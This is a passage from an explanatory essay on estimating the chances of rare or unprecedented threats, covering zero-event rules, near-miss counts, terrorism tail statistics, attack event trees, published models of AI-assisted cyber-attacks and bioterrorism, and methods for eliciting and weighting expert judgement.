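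If nuclear attacks mostly grow out of crises, however, the number of crises is a better measure of exposure than the number of years. Suppose there were 20 serious crises in the sixty years, an invented figure. Laplace's rule would then give a 5% chance of an attack in a decade with one crisis and 33% in a decade with ten. The formula depends only on the ratio of future exposure to past exposure, so the choice of unit matters most when crises are about to become more or less frequent.

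### What ignorance justifies

Assessors often defend these priors as neutral starting points for someone who knows nothing. Norton (2008) argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. The usual justification for these priors is the principle of indifference, which holds that people should assign equal probability to outcomes they have no reason to choose between. But the question about the week's hottest day showed that an equal split depends on how someone lists the possibilities. The two seismologists have the same problem, because being indifferent about the chance per decade contradicts being indifferent about the chance per year.

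One reply, in the spirit of Jeffreys, is to choose a prior that stays the same when someone redescribes the problem. Norton thinks this also fails, because the less people know, the more ways they can redescribe the problem without changing what they know. A prior that suits one description can contradict another. Equal probabilities make sense only for someone who already knows the right way to divide up the possibilities.

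Norton proposes giving every uncertain statement the same "ignorance" value, which is not a probability. This seems right as a description of knowing nothing, but like Shackle's degrees of surprise, it doesn't help a company decide whether to buy a defence. His argument makes it hard to call any prior neutral, but an assessor can still adopt one as an openly stated assumption. For the nuclear record, that means reporting both 7% and 14%, explaining why they differ, and then looking for information that might favour one of them.

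Winkler and colleagues show how much such information can help, using the example of a new dye for medical scans that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old dye caused them in 15 of every 10,000 patients. They take this old rate of 0.15% as the starting estimate and suppose doctors are 95% sure the new rate is below five times that. Those two judgements carry about as much weight as a trial of 28 patients. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk for the next patient is 0.02%, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%.

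### Borrowing from near misses

When an event has never happened, assessors can count its precursors, the incidents that might have led to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for reactor accidents since 1979. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, its staff study the operating history of American power plants and rank incidents by conditional core damage probability, which is the chance, given what went wrong, that everything else needed to damage the reactor core would have gone wrong too. A fault that lasts for some time counts as a precursor if it raises the chance of core damage by at least one in a million. The NRC listed one in 2024 at the FitzPatrick plant in New York state, where a failed gasket caused an oil leak in an emergency diesel generator.

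Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of accidents. If plants had 20 precursors in ten years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in core damage, the expected number would be 0.002, or one accident in 5,000 years. The method works for reactors because engineers know which safeguards remained after a fault and can test how often they fail.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. It gives no probability, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. In some accounts of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the commander of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In other accounts, the crew never came close to firing it.

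If each of the 60 incidents had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a nuclear war, the average risk between 1945 and 2018 was about 8% per decade. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the risk was under 1% per decade. The lack of a nuclear war since 1945 barely helps in choosing between these estimates, because it was likely under both. It is strong evidence against an average chance of 1 in 10, because 60 incidents would have had only about a 1 in 550 chance of passing without a war.

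Foiled and abandoned plots are the nearest equivalent for terrorism, but they are harder to use. Plotters hide their plans, so assessors see an unknown fraction of the precursors, whereas power plants have to report their faults. Ramzi Yousef's talk of flying a plane into CIA headquarters was a precursor of the September 11 attacks, but the authorities who heard of it had no good way to tell how close the idea was to an attack.

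### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Clauset and Woodard used data on smaller terrorist attacks to estimate the chance of an extreme one, much as hydrologists use ordinary floods to estimate the chance of an extreme flood. They began with 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 and removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people in their data. The largest remaining attack was the 2007 truck bombing at Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500.

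They then looked only at the tail, the attacks that had killed at least ten people, of which there were 994. The sizes of these attacks roughly followed a power law, in which the chance that an attack in the tail kills at least *x* people is:

(*x*/10)^−1.4

Attacks ten times as deadly are therefore about 25 times as rare. Each attack in the tail has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of reaching 2,749 deaths. With 994 such attacks, the expected number of that size is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, or 32%.

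This calculation treats the exponent as known exactly. To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from the list of attacks, refitted the curve to each one and averaged the results. They also tried other curves, because they could not tell from the data which was right.

| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of an attack that large, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
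| Power law, tail starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Their main estimate is 11% to 35%, and they conclude that an attack the size of September 11 was not a statistical outlier. The individual intervals are wider, from 6% to 67%. Using a second database with a broader definition of terrorism, they estimated 53%. For attacks in rich countries alone, the estimate was 3% when they estimated the start of the tail from the data and 23% when they fixed it at ten deaths.

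The method also worked well on artificial data with a known answer, but Clauset and Woodard had generated those data from a power law, so the test could not show whether a power law was the right choice for terrorism. The attacks before 1998, which were mostly international, provide better support. The estimate from those data alone was 48%, so the finding doesn't depend on the violence that came later. An analyst in 1998 could have used this kind of calculation to argue that an attack with thousands of deaths was realistic, but not to predict the use of airliners, the location in New York or al-Qaeda's involvement.

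Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of another attack as large as 9/11 between 2012 and 2021 for different numbers of deadly attacks a year. With about 400 a year, their three curves for the tail gave 4–12%. With 2,000, the number in 2007, they gave 19–46%, and with 10,000 they gave 64–94%. The forecast therefore depended at least as much on the future number of attacks as on the shape of the tail, which can't be used to predict that number.

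### When the old record stops applying

All these methods assume that the future will resemble the past. Clauset and Woodard think this is unlikely to hold in the long run, since technology and politics change. Their method also leaves out who the attackers are and what governments do to stop them, although past prevention has already affected which attacks are in the data. If a government stopped screening passengers, its record of few hijackings would be a poor guide to the following year.

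A further difficulty is that attackers switch methods, as they did after airports installed metal detectors. A method may have no recorded attacks simply because the alternatives were easier. Its empty record is then only weak evidence that the risk is low, and a defence that blocks the easier methods can make that record out of date.

A new technology can have the same effect, so a forecaster should first ask why nobody has carried out the attack. If capable groups existed but didn't want to do it, most of the old record still applies. If people wanted to do it but lacked the skill, and a new tool supplies that skill, the years without an attack are nearly irrelevant. Answering this requires looking at each step of the attack, because the tool may make only one of them easier.

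Counting only the years since the technology arrived makes the estimate depend mostly on the prior. After two years without an attack, Laplace's continuous rule would put the chance of one in the next ten years at 10/12, or 83%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule performs badly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

The approach that Winkler and colleagues took to the new dye seems better. The forecaster keeps the old rate as a starting point, adjusts it for what the technology changes, and counts the old record as a much shorter one. Suppose nobody has carried out some attack in 40 years. The Jeffreys prior gives a rate of 0.5/40, or 1.25% a year. The forecaster thinks the new tool triples the number of groups able to try, and so raises the rate to 3.75%. These figures are invented, but they show what the discount does:

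| Weight given to the old record | Rate now | After two quiet years | After an attack in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 40 years | 3.75% | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| Equivalent of 4 years | 3.75% | 2.5% | 23% |

Both forecasters begin with the same estimate, but the one who discounts the record changes that estimate much more in response to what happens next. A forecaster can choose the discount by asking how far off the adjusted rate might be, as the doctors did with their limit of five times the old risk. Someone who thinks the rate could easily be off by a factor of ten should give the old record very little weight.

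## Breaking a threat into steps

People who study terrorism and the misuse of AI analyze attacks step by step, using two kinds of diagram borrowed from engineers.

An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a pump failing or a group deciding to attack, and branches forwards at each point where things could go differently. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backwards to its causes. It joins the causes with "and" where the outcome needs all of them, and with "or" where any one is enough.

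For deliberate attacks, analysts usually end up with a product:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that every step succeeds × harm per successful attack

Suppose 20 groups each try once every two years, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes £50 million in damage. The expected harm is 20 × 0.5 × 0.01 × £50 million, or £5 million a year.

### How fragile the product is

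If an attack has ten steps and each has a 50% chance of succeeding, the whole attack succeeds about once in a thousand tries (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%). At 70% per step, the chance of success is 2.8%, and at 90% it is 35%. An expert would struggle to defend 50% over 70% for a step that nobody has attempted, but choosing 70% makes the final estimate nearly thirty times higher.

The analyst also chooses the number of steps. Listing the forms an event could take tends to raise its estimated probability, but listing the steps it needs tends to lower it, because each extra step with a chance below 100% reduces the product. Adding two steps with a 50% chance each to the chain of ten cuts the estimate to a quarter of its previous value, whether or not a real attacker would have to complete them.

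Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, drop any step that an attack could succeed without and any step whose failures an earlier step already covers. They also warn against splitting a threat too finely. Experts who estimate narrow steps may each picture a different attack, so their combined estimate may not match any one attack.

A simple chain also leaves out several things that help attackers:

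| Version of the ten-step attack | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt, one route, every step at 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 100 independent attempts | 9.3% |
| Two independent ways past every step, each at 0.5 | 5.6% |
| Half the attackers are skilled (0.9 per step) and half are not (0.1 per step) | 17% |

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula covers alternative ways past a step, so an attacker with two independent ways, each with a 0.5 chance of working, has a 0.75 chance of getting past it. Alternatives help most when the attacker can mix them from step to step. If one complete route has a 0.1% chance of success, adding a second, entirely separate route with the same chance raises the total only to about 0.2%.

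In the last row, the steps depend on each other. The average chance at each step is still 0.5, but an attacker who passes the first step is probably one of the skilled ones and will probably pass the rest. Multiplying still works if each probability is the chance of passing a step after passing all the earlier ones, which here would be 50%, 82%, 89% and then about 90% each time. An expert who considers each step on its own will estimate 50% for all ten, and the answer will be too low by a factor of more than 170.

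Dependence between attempts has the opposite effect. If a single group from this mixture tries 100 times, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 50%, because it either has the skill or it doesn't. Treating its attempts as independent would make success look nearly certain.

### Nine orders of magnitude

*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) compares published estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack. John Mueller, a political scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated, put it at about one in three billion. Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar who has long warned about it, thought an attack "more likely than not", which is more than a billion times Mueller's estimate. If Allison's phrase describes a decade instead of a year, his yearly figure is about 7%, still about 200 million times Mueller's.

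Multiplying probabilities can easily produce a gap like this. Twenty steps at one in three each give a combined probability of about 1 in 3.5 billion, while twenty steps at 97% each give 54%. But analysts would disagree less about each step if they had relevant cases to learn from.

Downes and Hobbs illustrate the shortage of cases with an event tree that Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, published in 2006. Bunn estimated a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism over the next decade, or about 3.4% a year. His inputs included a yearly chance of about 30% that a group would look for nuclear material on the black market, and a 20% chance that it would succeed. The evidence came from two groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had both tried and failed. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. Evidence about intent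 is no better, since some analysts treat terrorists' statements about weapons of mass destruction as plans and others treat them as rhetoric.

Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", a term they take from John Adams, who writes about risk. Their other example is an invasion by hostile aliens. They argue that nobody, however skilled at estimating, has enough relevant experience to give a meaningful probability for such risks. They also object that event trees put the steps in a fixed order and treat terrorist groups as interchangeable, although Aum Shinrikyo worked mostly in a rich country with an effective police force, while al-Qaeda sometimes had the support of a state.

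They would keep the models but use them to find out where analysts disagree. This seems right about the totals, but a tree can support some decisions without a reliable total. In a single chain, halving the chance of one necessary step halves the product, whatever the other numbers are. Bunn's model supported concentrating on the security of nuclear material, and that advice doesn't depend on whether the yearly risk is 3% or 0.003%. The total does matter for deciding how much to spend.

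### Attackers who react

Bunn acknowledged that terrorists might respond to better security by improving their own capabilities, but his tree could not represent this. The same problem led to a public dispute over bioterrorism. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, meant as the basis for a new assessment every two years. It then asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review the assessment.

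In its review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the National Research Council committee reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected that experts had to supply the probability that terrorists would choose each course of action, which nobody can do well without working out the terrorists' whole plan. In a passage that Downes and Hobbs quote, the committee wrote that these probabilities "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters".

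DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations". Defenders of event trees argued that intelligence agencies watch terrorist groups continually, so analysts can turn what the agencies learn into probabilities. Brown and Cox answered with their example of an attacker who knows more than the defender.

Analysts can instead calculate the attacker's choice. In adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out in 2009, the defender describes the attacker's decision, puts probabilities on what the attacker might want and believe, and works out the attacker's best option in each case. An option's estimated probability is the total probability of the cases in which it is best. Unlike ordinary game theory, in which an analyst looks for a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, this method doesn't need the usual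 assumption that each side knows what the other wants.

For example, suppose a group will attack either a port or a stadium. It would succeed 40% of the time at the port and 30% at the stadium. The defender guesses that the group values a success at the stadium between half and twice as much as one at the port, with every value in that range equally likely. The group attacks wherever its chance of success multiplied by the value is higher. It will choose the port if it values a success at the stadium less than 1.33 times as much (0.4/0.3), which has a probability of 56%.

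The defender is considering guards who would cut the success rate at the port to 10%:

| Method | Chance of a successful attack without guards | With guards |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree that keeps the port at 56% | 36% | 19% |
| Adversarial analysis, in which the group chooses again | 36% | 30% |

With the guards in place, the group always prefers the stadium. The event tree therefore makes the guards look about three times as useful as they are, because it shows a reduction of 17 percentage points instead of 6.

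Insurers have a practical interest in this kind of reasoning. In a paper on American terrorism insurance, RMS, a company that models catastrophes for them, notes that terrorism has a much shorter record than hurricanes or earthquakes, and that people often use this to explain insurers' caution. Gordon Woo, who worked on the company's terrorism models, has argued that attackers follow the path of least resistance. If he is right, game theory can partly make up for the lack of data, because protecting some targets makes attacks on others more likely in a predictable way.

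The defender still has to guess what the attacker wants. A game-theoretic model built on the FAA's assumption about al-Qaeda's aims would also have ruled out a suicide hijacking. Adversarial risk analysis at least lets the analyst include a second possible motive. It doesn't estimate how many groups want to attack, so the analyst still has to judge that.

### When the model itself may be wrong

A model can also give a very small number because its reasoning contains a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety of particle colliders as one of their cases. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then:

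P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A model gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its reasoning is right. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the model's figure. Serious mistakes in careful arguments are far more common than one in a billion, so when a model's output is that small, almost all of the total risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

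This argument counts heavily against the lowest estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism. If there is a 1% chance that Mueller's chain of steps is badly wrong, and the yearly risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1 in 100,000, which is still small but 30,000 times the original figure. Bunn's 3.4% would barely change. A 10% chance that his model was wrong and the true risk was zero would lower the total only to about 3.1%.

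The weak point is P(X | not A), because no model supports it and a determined pessimist could set it high enough to make any tiny risk look serious. One reasonable choice is the estimate the analyst would have given without the model, perhaps based on how long the event has gone without happening. The formula then limits how far multiplying a chain of guesses can lower the estimate below that starting point.

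### SaferAI's method

Murray and colleagues wrote their method for SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing the risks of AI. Companies that build AI mostly test what their systems can do, and add safeguards once a system passes some threshold. That doesn't show how much harm a capability would cause or how much a safeguard prevents. The method is meant to connect test results to harm in six steps:

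1. Choose the scenarios. The team combines types of actor, target and method of attack, which gives 560 combinations for cyber-attacks, and picks a small representative set.
2. Build a model of each scenario from the four factors in the product formula.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using incident records and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. At present these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
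5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could do a particular benchmark task and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

The method is appealing in practice mostly because of its fifth step, in which experts answer the questions for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Their answers produce a curve that relates benchmark score to risk. When a new AI system comes out, the team can use its score to estimate the risk without going back to the experts.

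For the third step, the team tested whether its reviewers were paying attention. They secretly changed 3 of the 12 probabilities that one cybersecurity expert was checking, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and it shows only that he could spot wrong numbers in a field with many past attacks.

The simulation draws a value for every factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's ranges, so if an expert thinks AI will help attackers at every step, that pessimism affects every factor in the run. The spread of results therefore reflects how much the experts' overall views differ.

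### Nine models of AI-assisted cyber-attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing emails sent by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. It took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics, and assumed that an attack fails if any included tactic fails. Experts estimated each tactic's chance of success, assuming the one before it had succeeded.

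The team used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They modelled two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The second was a hypothetical system that could reliably solve all the tasks in both. AI has improved a great deal since 2025, so today's systems are probably closer to the second level.

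Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to join a Delphi study, with two rounds of estimates and a discussion in between. With ten factors and five benchmark tasks, a single model can require 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

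For the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities for the steps were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these quantities, the total would be too low by a factor of 37 if all three were 70% too low. For the whole model, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times that of the simulated experts. The comparison doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

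The main results were:

- With the AI of October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and most of all in amateur phishing.
- With AI that could do every benchmark task, the estimates were higher again.
- No single factor explained the increase. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor.
- AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse.

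In the remaining two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and spying by states, the estimated losses fell. This was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the fall seems to be a side effect of how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the team calculated the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. Suppose the best guess without AI is 10 attacks a year, with a range from 0 to 200. The average is 40. If a simulated expert says that AI raises the best guess to 12 but gives a range of 5 to 30, the average drops to about 14. The estimated risk then falls sharply even though the expert thinks AI helps attackers.

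Murray and colleagues say that nobody should use the exact numbers for decisions yet, and they list many other limits. They assumed that attackers could use the AI without any restrictions and that defenders did not respond. They made no allowance for routes that nobody had listed, which was also a problem with the mechanics' fault trees. They also ignored that more people will probably attempt an attack once it is more likely to work. They asked experts about average damage, which probably understates losses that come mostly from rare disasters.

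The method's most serious limit for threats with no precedent is that it needs a starting figure. It estimates how much AI multiplies an existing risk. If nobody currently carries out a kind of attack, the numbers of actors and attempts are both zero, and multiplying zero by any increase gives zero. The team recognises this and says that such attacks pose a different problem. An analyst would have to choose an absolute number of future attackers, using zero-event methods or expert judgement.

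### Righetti's estimate for epidemics

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the AI governance organisation GovAI, covers the threat of an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starting an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Nobody has ever done this. Righetti chose values for six factors and multiplied them. The factors are the number of people with the education and money to try, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who could do the rest without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

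He then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work by ten percentage points and helps people make satisfactory plans. The changes below assume no new safeguards.

| Factor | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Graduates in science, technology, engineering or maths | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
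| Could do the rest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attempts a year by people able to succeed | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

The last row is the product of the rows above it. (Righetti's tables label the third row as the share "caught or stopped", but his totals are correct only if it is the share who get through.) Adding up the last row and multiplying by his 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic gives an annual chance of an epidemic of 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. His simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each factor, gives 0.15% and 1.05%. With an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

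In the table, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the expected attempts without AI. With AI, graduates account for 60%, because there are so many of them. The number of people able to succeed rises about elevenfold in the simulation, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks the newly capable people are less likely to want to try.

The willingness to try is probably the weakest input. Righetti rates the evidence for it as low, and his 90% range for PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. He based his estimate on past terrorists, who rarely considered epidemics, and on a survey of forecasters. He notes that terrorists' choice of weapons follows fashions, and that intelligence agencies may have better information. He also assumes that graduates and others would be twice as likely to try if AI made success easier. This is plausible, but without the doubling the same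 calculation gives 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%.

He also rates the evidence on laboratory success as low, although trials comparing people working with and without AI could improve it. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic is just as uncertain. Forecasters' answers to a related survey question split into a high cluster and a low one, so he gave the survey little weight and relied heavily on private conversations with experts. But because he uses the same 20% estimate with and without AI, an error in it would change both totals without changing the sevenfold increase.

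Natural pandemics provide better data for estimating deaths, but the estimate depends on how an analyst treats the largest ones. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages in most of Righetti's sources from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million.

Righetti's 90% ranges for the yearly chance are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to about 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. The reviewers read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates before they answered, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Individual reviewers still differed so much that some of their ranges for the same input did not overlap.

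When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness to attempt an attack to one in a million kept expected deaths below 33,000, but raising both took the figure above 100,000. If people become more willing to attempt an attack once they think they can carry it out, an estimate that treats skill and willingness as separate, as SaferAI's cyber models do, would miss most of that increase.

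## Questioning experts and combining their answers

Experts often disagree as widely as Righetti's reviewers did. Panel organisers have to decide whether the experts should talk to each other, whether they should agree on one answer, and how much weight to give each expert. For a rare threat, the rule for combining the answers can change the final figure sevenfold.

### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

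An organiser can have experts talk until they agree, or combine their separate answers with a formula. Hanea and Nane (2019) compare the two methods in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*. Experts who talk can share evidence, but they may also defer to a prominent colleague, and pressure to agree can hide disagreement. A formula can be checked. Organisers who use one have often limited discussion because they feared the experts' answers would stop being independent, although few studies have tested this and even fewer found any harm.

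RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Experts receive a briefing and answer privately, giving their reasons. A facilitator then sends them an anonymous summary of the answers, including the reasoning behind unusual ones, and the experts revise their own. This continues until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

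The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate.
2. Discuss: the organiser shows the group all the estimates without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of evidence and reasoning without seeking agreement.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second estimates with a formula.

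SaferAI used this protocol with its cybersecurity specialists. In the Sheffield method, developed by statisticians at the University of Sheffield, each expert privately describes a range of likely values, the facilitator turns each description into a probability curve, and the group discusses the differences. The method differs from the first protocol in its last step, where the experts agree on one curve by asking what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion.

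In 1999, discussion might have served the FAA better than any formula for combining estimates, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the experts share. But discussion would have helped only if at least one expert doubted that al-Qaeda wanted prisoners released.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed in the late 1980s testing experts and weighting their answers by their scores. His method, the classical model, uses seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. A panel on food-borne illness, for example, had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. For each question, experts give a low value, a median and a high value. They choose the low and high values so that they see a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance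 that it is above the high one.

The organiser then calculates two scores, which Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, explain in detail. For statistical accuracy, the organiser counts how many true answers fell below the low value, between the low value and the median, between the median and the high value, and above the high value. A well-calibrated expert should have about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers in these four places. If *s* is the share that actually fell in each place, *p* the expected share and *N* the number of questions, the mismatch is:

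2*N* × the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four places

The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The organiser reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means the expert's ranges were almost certainly wrong.

The information score measures how narrow the ranges are, compared with a background range wide enough to cover every expert's answers. Halving the width of a range roughly doubles the score. The expert's weight is then:

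weight = accuracy × information, or zero if accuracy is below a cut-off

In *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2016) explains that the cut-off encourages honesty, because with it experts get the highest weight in the long run only by stating what they believe. The organiser sets the cut-off at the level that gives the combined answer its best score on the seed questions.

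Suppose an engineer and a detective each answer ten seed questions, and the detective's ranges are about half as wide:

| | Engineer | Detective |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the low value | 0 | 1 |
| Between the low value and the median | 5 | 3 |
| Between the median and the high value | 5 | 3 |
| Above the high value | 0 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Information | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of the weight without a cut-off | 81% | 19% |

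The detective missed four answers out of ten, and narrow ranges don't make up for that. With a cut-off of 0.1, the detective would get no weight.

Giving an expert no weight is awkward, and Cooke and Goossens suggest telling clients that the other experts already supply that person's knowledge. In 15 of the 45 panels they review, a single expert received all the weight. The method also typically takes one to three months of someone's work per study.

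### How often experts pass the test

Delft's database has grown as organisations have paid for new studies. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analyse the 49 studies since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05. Recruiting more eminent experts would not avoid this, because good forecasting is not associated with citations or status, as Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources.

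The usual alternative to Cooke's performance weights is to weight all experts equally. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two methods on 33 studies, scoring each by accuracy multiplied by information. Performance weights scored higher in 32 studies, but that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. A fairer test sets the weights on 80% of the seed questions, scores the combined answer on the other 20%, and repeats this for every possible split. On that test, performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of the later set of 49.

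Performance weights do better out of sample because they produce narrower ranges. Their average accuracy score on the held-back questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Both scores are acceptable, since a perfectly calibrated assessor would be expected to score 0.5. But someone preparing for a surprise attack may care more about whether the range contains the truth than about how narrow it is, and by that measure equal weights did slightly better.

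Some experts might have scored well by luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, two or three of the 49 real panels should have had a higher average accuracy than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. The researchers estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

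### The dispute over performance weights

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. He removed the seed questions one at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same approach to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but it disappeared when they extended the test to 40.

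Cooke objects that testing weights by removing one question at a time favours equal weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. If experts are weighted by how well they fit the record, these two get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who said 80% fits the remaining tosses four times as well and gets four times the weight, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance. Removing a head likewise gives the missing head a 32% chance. Over ten tosses, the test makes the combined forecast look almost 90 times worse than it is, measured by the probability it gives to the results.

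In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) split the seed questions of 13 studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, and Clemen's 14 studies probably understated their advantage. However, the weights can be unstable in a single panel. In a study of ice sheets, only eight of the 20 experts received any weight in any of the 560 splits, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method but not any particular set of weights.

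Cooke and his co-authors produced most of the favourable evidence, using the same scores that define the weights. But their data are public, and outsiders including Clemen have reanalysed them. Cooke and Goossens also see no scientific objection to equal weights if the combined answer has an acceptable accuracy score, but a client can check that only by asking seed questions.

### Seed questions for an attack nobody has seen

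Seed questions need known answers, and an attack that has never happened provides none, so the questions must come from related subjects. But skill in one subject may not carry over to another. Cooke and Goossens report that performance on general knowledge questions doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field. They advise organisers without relevant seed questions to drop performance weights and settle for a survey of opinion or an agreed balance of interests.

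Even seed questions from the right field can fail. In a study of space debris, they asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular years. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied irregularly. A study of dike failures came closer to the problem of extreme threats. Experts compared predicted with measured water levels about two metres above normal, and the organisers used the results to weight the experts' answers about levels more than 3.5 metres above normal.

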